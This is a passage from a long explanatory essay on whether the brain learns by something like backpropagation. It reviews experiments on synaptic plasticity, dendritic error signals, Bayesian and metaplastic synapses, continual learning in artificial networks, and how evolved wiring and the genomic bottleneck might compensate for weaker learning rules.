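The theory's timing has also changed. In *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020), an earlier statement of the theory, an outcome arrives about every 100 milliseconds, while a full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds in the 2026 version.

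### A test in slices of mouse brain

*Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, 2026) tested whether synapses respond to changes in activity. The researchers used slices of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and stimulated the fibres that run from area CA3 to neurons in area CA1. They stimulated the fibres at 25 or 50 pulses a second while injecting a weak or strong current into the receiving neuron, so that activity was low or high on both sides of the synapse together.

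Each episode lasted 200 milliseconds, and the level could change halfway through. The first half stood for a prediction and the second for an outcome. The researchers ran ten episodes and then measured how strongly the neuron responded to test pulses. Their rule for the weight change is

change = (sending activity · receiving activity in the second half) − (the same product in the first half)

If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2, the rule gives +3 for a rise, −3 for a fall and 0 for steady activity. A simple Hebbian rule would instead add the two products. The values below are the synapse's measured strength after 30 to 35 minutes, as a multiple of its strength beforehand, with standard errors.

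| Activity | Difference rule | Hebbian sum | Measured strength | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | +3 | 5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High, then low | −3 | 5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| Low throughout | 0 | 2 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High throughout | 0 | 8 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The most convincing result is the contrast between rising and falling activity. Total activity was the same in both conditions, but rising activity strengthened synapses and falling activity weakened them. The difference of 0.69 is almost four times its standard error, and no rule that depends only on total activity can explain it. The evidence that steady activity has no effect is weaker. Synapses with rising activity ended up 0.30 stronger than those with low steady activity, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.21. Under the Hebbian rule, high steady activity should have strengthened synapses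 most. It clearly did not, though its difference from rising activity is only about twice the standard error.

The experiment covered one type of synapse, found outside the neocortex, in tissue from mice 16 to 18 days old. The researchers also imposed the activity on both sides of the synapse, so the tissue wasn't predicting anything. More importantly, they always raised or lowered activity on the two sides together, whereas in the two-weight network the input to the hidden unit stays at 1 and w1 has to learn from the change in the hidden unit's activity alone. Jang and colleagues list the coordination between the two sides as an open question.

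Experiments suggest how a synapse could measure the difference between a prediction and the outcome. Two enzymes that respond to calcium, CaMKII and DAPK1, compete to strengthen or weaken the synapse. If CaMKII responded faster, its level would mostly reflect the outcome while DAPK1's would still reflect the earlier prediction, so the balance between them would depend on the difference. Nobody has yet shown that the enzymes respond at these speeds.

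### Teaching signals for individual neurons

Error signals are hard to recognise in a living animal because nobody knows what each neuron contributes to behaviour. Valerio Francioni, who worked in Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, compared the problem to recording someone's brain while they practise the piano. The recording would show which changes go along with learning, but not which neurons should be more or less active for them to play better.

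Harnett's team solved this by choosing how each neuron would contribute. As MIT described in March 2026, they used a brain-computer interface, which translates neural activity directly into an output, to link eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a visual display. To earn a sugary reward, the mouse had to make some of these neurons more active and others less active. The mice got occasional rewards by chance at first, and within a week they had learned to activate the right group. Francioni used a microscope and fluorescent indicators to track activity in the neurons' dendrites and cell bodies every day.

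The two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites as the mice learned. When the team inhibited these signals, the mice failed to learn the task. Harnett called this the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from signals tailored to individual neurons. The opposite signals are hard to explain with broadcast reward alone, in which, as he put it, all neurons and synapses "basically get only one signal". Dendrites do more than carry errors, so inhibiting them could have blocked learning for other reasons, but together the two results are strong evidence that the mice learned from neuron-specific signals.

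The experiment doesn't show how the signals came to be right. The researchers assigned the neurons' roles, so neither evolved wiring nor earlier experience could have specified which neurons should become more active. The mouse's brain had to find out, perhaps by comparing chance variations in activity with what happened on the display. Node perturbation works in a similar way, and with ten neurons it would be only about ten times slower than learning from exact gradients. A mouse could still learn the task that way in a week of practice, but the same method would be extremely slow across millions of neurons.

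The ten neurons also controlled the display directly, much like the output units of an artificial network, so the experiment didn't test how credit reaches hidden units. Other algorithms can also produce neuron-specific signals. Target propagation, for example, gives each neuron its own target and would produce opposite signals in the two groups, as backpropagation would.

### Trial and error in the cerebellum

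The cerebellum, which helps to fine-tune movement, may come closest to using node perturbation. Its Purkinje cells receive signals from many parallel fibres and a powerful input from a climbing fibre, which carries information about errors. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* discusses a proposal by Bouvier and colleagues that a parallel-fibre synapse weakens only if it is active during a spontaneous climbing-fibre signal and a second climbing-fibre signal follows an error. With only one of these two signals, the synapse would strengthen or stay the same.

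The spontaneous signal would act as a random nudge, and the later one would indicate that the nudge had made the movement worse. But the rule contradicts the usual view of these synapses, and existing data on eye movements don't support it. Even if the rule is right, it may not extend to the cortex. In the cerebellum, errors reach Purkinje cells through a dedicated input, the climbing fibre, and nobody has found an equivalent for cortical neurons.

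### Different rules on different branches

If apical dendrites carry errors and basal dendrites carry ordinary input, their synapses might learn in different ways. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Their abstract, which appears in Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025), describes two rules within the same neurons. Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, while apical synapses tended to do so if nearby synapses were active at the same time. Blocking the neurons' spikes made basal synapses strengthen less but did not affect apical ones.

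The basal rule looks Hebbian, which seems to count against O'Reilly's proposal, but not decisively, because a synapse whose activity rises together with the neuron's firing would also score highly on coincidence. The apical result is more of a problem for the Kolen-Pollack rule, in which a return connection changes in proportion to the activity of the neuron it feeds back to. If apical synapses are those return connections, and spikes represent that activity, blocking the spikes should have stopped the synapses from learning, but it did not.

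The data show what predicts that a synapse will strengthen, but not whether the strengthening reduces an error. Komiyama's claim in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* goes further than that, saying the finding "fundamentally changes" how scientists understand the brain's solution to credit assignment.

Other experiments suggest that learning affects the tuft differently from other dendrites. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) taught mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, tuft dendrites in the auditory cortex responded more strongly to sound but basal dendrites did not, and the neurons fired more.

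In *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites*, mice learned to distinguish two directions of whisker movement, only one of which led to a reward. As they learned, their tuft dendrites became more selective for both directions equally. Repeated exposure to the movements without learning the task did not have this effect. The change persisted after the rewards stopped. If reward simply strengthened whatever came before it, selectivity for the rewarded direction should have increased more. The result is consistent with learning guided by a signal about what the task requires, although reward may still switch that learning on.

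A tuft may carry several signals at once. *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks* reports that, in mice performing a licking task, spikes in a tuft dendrite coincided with periods of input specific to that dendrite. Backpropagation requires only one error signal per neuron. The additional signals could mean that branches learn separately, or that the tuft does something other than learning.

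### Learning from a single event

Errors often arrive long after the activity that caused them. Engineers' local rules handle this delay with eligibility traces. One form of learning in the hippocampus, behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP), has a trace that lasts for seconds. It depends on a plateau potential, a prolonged electrical event in the far dendrites of a CA1 neuron.

The review *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* explains that a single plateau can strengthen inputs from CA3 neurons. Many of these neurons are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The input can come seconds before or after the plateau. Strong input, reduced inhibition and certain chemical signals make a plateau more likely, for example when an animal explores somewhere new.

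A Hebbian synapse learns from the neuron's own firing, so it mostly reinforces responses the neuron already has, whereas a plateau can give the neuron a new one. In CA1, inputs from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area, trigger plateaus and so act as a training signal for the inputs from CA3. According to Jang and colleagues, the entorhinal inputs can carry cues that predict reward, which would explain why unusually many CA1 neurons respond to rewarded places. BTSP resembles target propagation more than backpropagation because the training signal specifies when the neuron should be active, rather than how much its activity contributed to an error.

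O'Reilly thinks BTSP quickly adapts a brain area's output neurons to current needs, while slower error-driven learning builds the underlying representations. He cites evidence that BTSP's changes in CA1 are mostly temporary, and that inhibition stops them from going too far. Similar learning occurs in layer 5 of the neocortex, whose neurons provide much of the neocortex's output, but the signal that trains them is unclear.

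If O'Reilly is right, BTSP can't be the brain's substitute for backpropagation. Networks that train only their top layer improve with computation far more slowly than fully trained ones, as the language-model experiments on direct feedback alignment showed. BTSP also shows only how much a hippocampal neuron can learn from one example, and we would have to count the operations involved to know whether it learns much from each.

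### How accurate are the brain's errors?

Harnett's experiment shows that neurons can receive signals with the right sign, but a wide range of gradient alignments would fit that result. Suppose each of ten neurons contributes equally to the display, and each receives an error signal of the same size. If all ten signals have the correct sign, their alignment with the true gradient is 1. If eight are correct and two are wrong, it is

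(8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

By the earlier formula, the guaranteed progress at an alignment of 0.6 is only 36% of that with the exact gradient. In both cases, the two groups would still receive opposite signals on average.

Even the sign is unknown for the rest of the brain. Millions of other neurons influence the ten, and measuring how well their errors align would require knowing how each one affects the display through all its connections. Komiyama's team had the reverse problem, because they could watch synapses change but didn't know what each neuron contributed to the movement.

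Nobody appears to have followed an error through several cortical areas and compared it at each stage with the neurons' actual effects. An approximate method would be most likely to fail across several areas, because mismatches at successive stages can compound. O'Reilly's two-way connections could in principle carry errors that far, but the slice experiment tested a single synapse, and the brain-computer interface experiment tested neurons that controlled the output directly.

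### Is backpropagation the right thing to look for?

Some of these findings suggest that the question of whether the brain does backpropagation is badly posed. If one neuron follows different rules on different branches, and the hippocampus can learn from a single plateau potential as well as from gradual changes, the answer may differ from synapse to synapse. O'Reilly himself proposes two kinds of learning in the same CA1 neurons.

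In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Adam Marblestone warned against assuming that the brain follows gradients at all. He mentioned Bayesian belief propagation as an alternative, in which parts of a network exchange probabilities until they reach a consistent interpretation, but he wasn't aware of any account of how dendrites might do this. Many learning rules in neuroscience are also much simpler than backpropagation. One example strengthens a synapse if both neurons were active and dopamine arrived within about three seconds.

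He expected the design of neural circuits to have something to do with a form of learning in dendrites similar to backpropagation. But he suggested that some theories in neuroscience may survive mainly because they explain some of the data and are simple enough for people to think of. Backpropagation has another such advantage, because engineers had already worked out its mathematics and shown that it works.

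O'Reilly argues that researchers have put so much effort into finding learning algorithms that something more powerful than backpropagation looks increasingly unlikely. This argument is weaker for brains than for digital computers, where most of the search took place.

A more basic difficulty is that a gradient depends on the objective being optimised. Marblestone pointed out that the visual cortex isn't obviously optimised for recognising objects. It might instead be predicting future inputs and rewards, and each objective would have a different gradient. An experimenter who compared synaptic changes with the wrong gradient could find a poor match even if the brain was following its own gradient exactly. Harnett's team avoided this problem by defining success themselves, but outside such a task nobody knows what the cortex is minimising, or whether it minimises any single quantity.

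## Could synapses learn better than stochastic gradient descent?

Most of the brain experiments concern the direction in which a synapse should change. A synapse also has to change by the right amount and keep that change while it learns other things. Plain SGD handles both crudely, because it uses one step size for every weight and lets new examples overwrite what it learned from old ones. Some neuroscientists think synapses do better. If they are right, a brain could have less accurate gradients than a machine and still learn more from each one.

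### A weight with an error bar

Suppose a weight has to match a target value, and each example gives a noisy reading of that target. The learner keeps its current guess and a variance v, which measures how uncertain the guess is. With an input of 1, the best response to a new reading is to move the guess by this fraction of the error:

step = v / (v + noise variance)

The variance then shrinks to v · (1 − step). If v starts at 1 and the noise variance is also 1, the first step is 1/2 of the error and v falls to 1/2. The next two steps are 1/3 and 1/4.

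If the guess starts at 0 and the readings are 2, 0.5 and 2, the guess moves to 1, then 0.83, then 1.125. This last value is the average of the three readings and the starting guess. Plain SGD with a fixed step of 0.1 moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.23 and 0.41, so it is still close to where it started. The average squared error over many such cases is:

| Examples seen | Shrinking step | Fixed step of 0.1 |
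|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The fixed step is too small at first and too large later, when it keeps chasing the noise in the latest readings.

Engineers commonly get the same benefit by lowering one shared step size over time. Tracking uncertainty separately for each synapse helps only if the uncertainties differ, and they do, because a synapse learns nothing while its input is silent. If one input has been active in 100 examples and another in only 10, the next step should be about 1/102 of the error for the busy synapse and 1/12 for the quiet one, so no shared schedule suits both. *Rapid Bayesian learning in the mammalian olfactory system* describes a model of smell that combines a shared decline in step size over time with a separate factor for each cell.

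The advantage also shrinks if the target moves. If drift adds 0.01 to the variance before every example, the best step levels off at about 0.095, so the fixed step of 0.1 is almost ideal in the long run.

### Do real synapses track their uncertainty?

In 2021, Laurence Aitchison and colleagues proposed that real synapses learn in roughly this way. Their hypothesis is Bayesian, meaning that a synapse combines what it has already learned with new evidence according to how reliable each is. The change in a synapse's strength is approximately

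(v / noise variance) · input · feedback − (strength − typical strength) / τ

The last term slowly pulls the synapse back toward a typical strength, over a time set by τ. The variance falls whenever the input is active and otherwise drifts back up.

Simulations of a single neuron tested three kinds of feedback: a noisy error, an all-or-nothing signal like the one climbing fibres carry in the cerebellum, and a reward that gave the size of the error but not its sign. In all three cases, synapses that tracked uncertainty learned better than synapses with a fixed step size, even one tuned to its best value. In a recurrent network where only the output weights learned, tracking uncertainty reduced the squared error about tenfold. The comparison was with a single fixed step size, not the adaptive methods that engineers use.

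To test the idea on real synapses, Aitchison's group added a second hypothesis, that a synapse's response varies more from spike to spike when its strength is more uncertain. Inputs that fire more often provide more information, so their synapses should respond more consistently. The theory predicts that the variance of the response divided by its mean is proportional to one over the square root of the input's firing rate, which gives a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, the slope was −0.62. The reported significance levels imply a standard error of about 0.2, so the data would also fit slopes from about −0.2 to −1.

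*Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* (Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2024) discusses a second piece of evidence. In an experiment on another layer of visual cortex, synapses that released their chemical signal more reliably strengthened less, as expected if reliable synapses are more certain. But the group, which includes Aitchison, also found a rival explanation. Reliable transmission takes energy, for instance to pump out the calcium that triggers release. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and penalised each synapse's reliability. The networks made their most important synapses the most reliable, and these tended to have busy inputs and small learning steps.

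Both signatures therefore appear in networks that nobody designed to track uncertainty. The link with learning steps is partly built in, because the researchers trained the networks with Adam, which takes smaller steps for weights with large gradients. They also proved a connection between the two accounts, so evolution may have produced Bayesian synapses by saving energy. They write that telling the accounts apart would require knowing whether other brain areas use a synapse's variability as information about uncertainty.

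In other models, synaptic variability serves different purposes. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* describes synapses whose random neurotransmitter release saves energy and helps protect old memories. In *Network Plasticity as Bayesian Inference* (Kappel, Habenschuss and colleagues, 2015), random changes in the wiring let a network keep moving among many good configurations instead of settling on one.

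The comparison with machines depends more on whether each synapse adjusts its own step size than on what the variability is for. Only the experiment on reliability and strengthening addresses this directly, and it compared different synapses. Nobody appears to have followed one synapse in a living animal to see whether its steps shrink as evidence accumulates.

A complete Bayesian learner would also track how its uncertainties about different synapses are related. Suppose two synapses each start with a variance of 1, and both are active in one example with a noise variance of 1. That example mostly provides information about the sum of their strengths. If only the first synapse is active in the next example and the response is too weak, the first should rise by 0.4 of the error and the second should fall by 0.2 of it, even though the second synapse's input was silent. *Learning as filtering*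 includes such relations in a model of spiking neurons and uses them to explain why some synapses weaken when others on the same neuron strengthen. But a neuron with 10,000 synapses has about 50 million pairs, far too many for each synapse to track.

### Synapses that remember at several speeds

Even a well-chosen change to a synapse helps little if later learning erases it. Synapses are especially prone to this because their strength has a limited range and precision. Suppose each synapse has two possible strengths, and every new memory resets a random half of the synapses. With the human brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the trace of a new memory starts about five million times as strong as the background noise. It then halves with each further memory, so after 23 memories it is weaker than the noise. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) explains that the capacity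 of such a network grows only with the logarithm of its size, too slowly to account for how much animals remember.

Synapses that change less readily keep memories longer but record each one more faintly. Metaplasticity, a change in how easily a synapse changes, offers a way around this tradeoff. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, modelled a synapse as a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, so strengthening the synapse adds liquid and weakening it removes liquid. Liquid flows slowly from the first beaker into the others and can flow back. Each beaker is twice as wide as the one before, and each tube is half as wide, so each additional beaker responds about four times more slowly.

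A long history of strengthening fills the deeper beakers. A single weakening then doesn't last, because liquid flows back and refills the first beaker. The same weakening lasts if the history is short. The synapse is therefore harder to change after many events have pushed it the same way than after only a few, even if its current strength is the same in both cases.

In this model, a memory's strength falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, whereas in earlier models with complex synapses it fell in inverse proportion to time itself. A memory that starts 10⁷ times as strong as the noise would last for about 10⁷ further memories in the earlier models, or about four months at one memory a second, and for about 10¹⁴ in this one. Benna and Fusi put the gain for a human brain at a factor of almost ten million. Each synapse needs few parts to do this. By their formula, 23 beakers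 would cover 10¹⁴ memories, and the slowest beaker may need only two distinguishable levels.

The calculation assumes that memories are random and unrelated, and that an ideal observer can read every synapse. The model also loses most of its advantage unless strengthening and weakening are balanced.

The ten-million-fold gain is relative to other limited synapses, not to the weights in a computer. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, notes that complexity matters when synapses can change only with limited precision. Models from the 1980s ignored those limits and already had capacities proportional to the number of synapses. A weight that a computer stores to seven significant digits is much closer to those idealised synapses. Much of the gain therefore gives imprecise synapses a capacity that digital weights have from the start.

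### Forgetting in artificial networks

Precise weights don't stop artificial networks from forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2018) tested whether the beakers would help by giving every weight of a game-playing network 30 of them and training the network alternately on two simple games, balancing a pole and catching fruit. Ordinary networks with several different step sizes learned to balance the pole at first, but often could not relearn it after training on the other game. The network with beakers relearned it quickly every time.

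The beakers also helped when a network learned a single game. Game-playing networks usually store past experiences and train on a shuffled sample, so that they don't forget situations they haven't met recently. Without this store, no ordinary network kept a good pole-balancing strategy, but the network with beakers learned to balance perfectly in most runs. On the fruit game, where forgetting was less of a problem, the ordinary network learned slightly faster. In early tests on Atari games, which are harder, the networks with beakers did worse.

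Recent work mostly uses one extra number per weight instead of 30. In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) gave each weight a variance and a rule much like Aitchison's. They trained a small network on 200 versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels scrambled differently. The network reached 91.3% accuracy on the most recent versions, compared with 88.5% and 87.0% for two established methods that protect important weights and have to be told when the task changes.

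The rule is designed to forget old tasks, which helps it keep learning new ones. A similar Bayesian rule without forgetting remembered more across all 200 versions, but the uncertainty in its synaptic weights became so small that its accuracy on new versions fell below 70%.

Cottart, Ballet and colleagues (2026), in *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the test to 1,000 versions, training on each image once, one at a time. They also developed a rule for weights that can only be +1 or −1. Aguilar, Zainal and Kavehei (2026), in *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning*, tried a harder problem, learning the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 ten at a time.

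| Metaplastic rule | Test | Accuracy | Best rival | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnet and colleagues | last 5 of 1,000 scrambled MNIST tasks | 91.7% | 81.8% | 66.6% |
| Cottart and colleagues, two-valued weights | the same | 90.3% | 41.1% | 29.4% |
| Aguilar and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ten categories at a time | 27.3% | 17.6% | 7.6% |

The first two rows measure memory of recent tasks only. In the last row, the network also had a small store of old images, so it didn't rely on its synapses alone to remember. An ordinary network trained on all the CIFAR-100 categories mixed together reached 67.8%, and no method in the test came near that. Protecting old knowledge also made new categories harder to learn. On the study's measure of resistance to new learning, Aguilar and colleagues' network did about 12 percentage points worse than one trained with Adam.

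The metaplastic rules help a network keep more of what it has learned, but there is little sign that they help it learn faster. When Cottart and colleagues trained on a single version of MNIST, Bonnet's rule reached 96.1% accuracy and plain SGD reached 96.0%.

Uncertainty can also reduce the number of weight updates. Cottart and colleagues gave their network the correct answer for an image, and updated its weights, only when several randomly drawn copies of the network disagreed about that image. When some categories were much more common than others, the network reached the same accuracy with up to 32 times fewer updates. The copies need extra forward passes, which take little computation with two-valued weights but make the total saving in operations smaller than 32-fold. This is still one of the clearer examples of a synapse-like property that reduces the computation needed to learn.

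### A better step in the wrong direction

All of these networks got their gradients from backpropagation. Bonnet and colleagues used it to calculate how the strength and variance of each weight should change. In Kaplanis and colleagues' experiments, Adam calculated the weight changes that the beakers received. Aitchison's group assumed that each neuron already receives a feedback signal and left open where it comes from. O'Reilly points out that gradient descent can train probabilistic models, so a Bayesian learner can still follow a gradient.

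Adjusting step sizes by uncertainty can make a bad error signal more harmful, as the two-weight network from earlier sections shows. Its gradient is 3 for w1 and 2 for w2. Moving each weight against its gradient reduces the loss for any two positive step sizes, provided the steps are small. Suppose the error returns to w1 through a connection of strength −1 instead of 3, so the rule computes −1 for w1 and 2 for w2. If both weights have the same step size, the loss still falls, because the correct change to w2 outweighs the wrong change to w1. But if w1 is twice as uncertain as w2 and has twice the step size, the loss rises.

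Taking the best possible steps can't fully make up for a noisy signal, because it doesn't add information that the feedback lacks. If random nudges to a million other weights give each reading a noise variance of a million, 1,000 examples reduce the variance of a synapse's estimate from a starting value of 1 by only about 0.1%. A consistently wrong signal is worse, because the synapse becomes steadily more certain of a wrong value.

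Bayesian synapses can, however, do part of the credit assignment within a neuron. When a neuron receives a single error, its synapses have to divide the correction among themselves, and those more likely to be wrong should change more. Suppose two synapses each have an input of 1, their weights have variances of 1 and 0.1, and the noise variance is 1. The best response is to change the first weight by 0.48 of the error and the second by 0.05, whereas the gradient would change both equally. But this uncertainty can't be used to work out how much a neuron contributed to an error several layers away.

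### Machines already adapt their steps

Adam is a fairer comparison than plain SGD. It keeps two extra numbers for each weight, the running averages of its gradient and its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second.

On the stretched loss from the section on exact gradients, ½ · (100a² + b²), at a = 1 and b = 10, plain SGD moves ten times further along a than along b, while Newton's method moves ten times further along b than along a, straight to the lowest point. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same distance. Bonnet and colleagues show that the variances in their Bayesian rule settle at values roughly inversely proportional to the curvature, so the rule then moves in roughly the same direction as Newton's method.

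On this loss, the Bayesian rule would step in a better direction than Adam. But the loss is unusually simple, because the best value of a doesn't depend on b. Weights in real networks interact, and one variance per weight can't represent those interactions, as with the silent synapse above.

Machines can account for some of these interactions instead of adjusting each weight separately. The natural gradient corrects each step for how strongly combinations of weights affect the network's predictions. The full correction has the same N² problem as Newton's method, but optimisers such as K-FAC and Shampoo approximate corrections of this kind with two smaller tables per layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the tables hold two million numbers, or two per weight, as many as Adam stores. Using them takes extra arithmetic and requires combining information from across the layer,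 which a single synapse can't do. The main comparisons in the continual-learning studies don't include these optimisers.

Synapses seem to have an advantage over Adam in how long they retain information. With Kaplanis and colleagues' settings, the influence of a squared gradient on Adam's average falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after 10,000. An influence that decayed with the inverse square root of time would still be at 1% after 10,000 steps. Aguilar and colleagues describe their rule as scaling gradients in the opposite way from Adam, but both take smaller steps where squared gradients have been large. The more important difference is that their rule is meant to retain information about which weights mattered long after Adam has lost it. Bonnet and colleagues found the same advantage when they split tasks into pieces and interleaved them. Their rule beat Adam by 2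 to 17 percentage points, although Adam improved as the data became more mixed.

Training on a shuffled mixture avoids much of this problem when all the data are available at the start. But if a machine retrains on everything each time a new task arrives, learning 1,000 equal tasks takes about 500 times as much computation as learning each task once. A learner whose synapses kept old knowledge intact could avoid this repetition and so learn far more per operation. A brain stores far less than a complete record of its experience, so it needs such synapses more than a data centre does. In Aguilar and colleagues' test, however, the best rule for learning in sequence classified fewer than half as many pictures correctly as ordinary training on the shuffled mixture did.

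## Can evolved wiring make up for a weaker learning rule?

Synapses that adjust their own step sizes still learn only from the animal's own experience. Artificial networks usually start with random weights, but a brain starts with wiring that evolution has shaped. If that wiring is good enough, a brain could use a weaker rule than backpropagation and still learn everything it needs.

### What animals can do at birth

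Zador (2019) argued in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning algorithms. A colt walks within hours of birth and a newborn spider is ready to hunt, so they have almost no time to learn these skills. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

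Zador also explained why evolution would favour this. Suppose two species perform equally well as adults, but one reaches 98% of that performance at birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it breeds sooner. Learning is useful when the world changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

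Innate structure can also speed up learning. Place cells in the hippocampus already form a rough map when rat pups first leave the nest. Rats then learn a separate map for each new environment.

In his slides for a talk, *Critique of Pure Learning*, Zador goes further and says that animal learning is no better than machine learning. Laboratory animals need careful training that builds on what they already do by instinct. He doubts that people learn much better than other apes and credits human success to culture, which lets each generation inherit far more than its genes contain.

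### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing where every synapse connects would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even one bit per synapse, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

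Some animals have genomes large enough to list every connection between their neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 200 million bits, while a table of all its possible connections needs only about 90,000 bits. A mammal's genome is too small for this, so it has to contain rules for wiring instead. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, specifies a grid of any size.

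A genetic rule that takes few bits to encode can help learning a lot if it applies to many connections. In the earlier ImageNet tests, return connections with the right signs but standard sizes recovered most of backpropagation's accuracy. A genome has no room to store the right sign for every synapse, but it could specify that two types of cell always excite each other. Evolved wiring might therefore help a brain solve the weight transport problem.

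Zador suggests that the bottleneck may even help, because a small genome has to favour general rules over quirks of one environment. He points out that one species of lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so our genome could have evolved to be larger.

### Networks with a compressed genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small genome can produce a capable network. Their genome is a small network that takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the full network briefly, trained the genome network to reproduce its weights, and used the reproduced weights as the full network's next starting point. They repeated this cycle 500 times.

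| Task | Weights in the full network | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random weights would score 10% on either task. On CIFAR-10, the compressed genome gave the network only a head start. From there, it improved along the same curve as a randomly initialized network that had been trained to the same accuracy. In a control on the digits, shuffling the generated weights returned accuracy to chance, but the network still learned much faster than usual. Part of the benefit there must have come from the overall spread of weight sizes, which takes very few bits to specify, and not from the wiring.

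The genome for digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. The CIFAR-10 genome cut training on photographs of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original weights did the same.

The clearest sign that compression favours general solutions came from training networks to make a simulated cheetah run. Networks that started from random weights often learned to slide the cheetah along on its back or tumble it forward, while those with a compressed genome made it run normally. When the experimenters raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks adapted much faster than uncompressed ones. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to recurrent networks and reports that, on two tasks, heavily compressed networks performed as well as those trained directly.

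Shuvaev and colleagues' method uses gradient descent in both loops and uses each generation's learned weights to update the genome. Animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes. The experiments show how much ability a small genome can encode, but not whether natural selection could produce such a genome or whether a brain-like learning rule could build on that ability.

### Selecting for the ability to learn

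Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the starting weights of neural networks. Each network in a population trained briefly by backpropagation, and its score after training decided whether it had offspring. The offspring inherited the weights it had before training, plus small random changes. Selection therefore favoured networks that learned well, whether or not they performed well at the start.

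In a task that required learning which attributes belong to which plants and animals, a randomly initialised network needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target, while a network evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Evolution hadn't built the answers into the network, since its error before training was no lower than when evolution began. In a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks kept it up for about five of a possible 1,000 time steps, the same as untrained networks. Their choices of direction did resemble those of successful networks more than chance would predict.

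The journal eLife called the work useful but its evidence incomplete, and its reviewers identified several gaps. The study had no control that alternated brief training with random changes but left out selection, so it's unclear how much selection contributed. The offspring inherit every weight, which is more information than a genome can hold. The networks also evolved on the same task that the experimenters later used to measure learning speed, whereas evolution would have to prepare an animal for a range of tasks. One reviewer noted that the method closely resembles earlier ones, in a line of research that goes back to a 1987 paper by Hinton and Steven Nowlan.

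The same reviewer suggested that evolution may have spread the network's internal responses to different items so far apart that learning only had to adjust the output layer. A local, brain-like rule can compute the exact gradient for that layer, because no later layers have to pass errors back to it. An evolved starting point of this kind would shorten learning and also remove the need for backpropagation on that task.

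Otherwise, evolved wiring only partly makes up for a weak learning rule. A rule with an alignment of 0.3 guarantees only about one eleventh of backpropagation's progress per step, so it needs roughly eleven times as many steps. If the speed-up that Midler and Vazquez found carried over to such a rule, the evolved network would learn about as fast as a randomly initialised one does by backpropagation. But a network with the same evolved wiring and exact gradients would still learn about eleven times faster than either.

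### Evolution combined with local rules

A direct test would pair an evolved start with a local rule, and a few experiments come close. *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020) uses no backpropagation at all. Each network begins its life with random weights, which then change at every time step while it acts. If o_i and o_j are the activities on the two sides of a connection, its weight changes by

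η · (A · o_i · o_j + B · o_i + C · o_j + D)

Evolution sets the five coefficients separately for every connection, according to how much reward the network collects. The learning rule is local, and reward affects which coefficients survive but not how the weights change during a network's life. However, the genome needs five numbers for every weight, so it isn't a bottleneck. Evolution could store a solution to the task in the coefficients, in which case learning would mostly unpack that solution.

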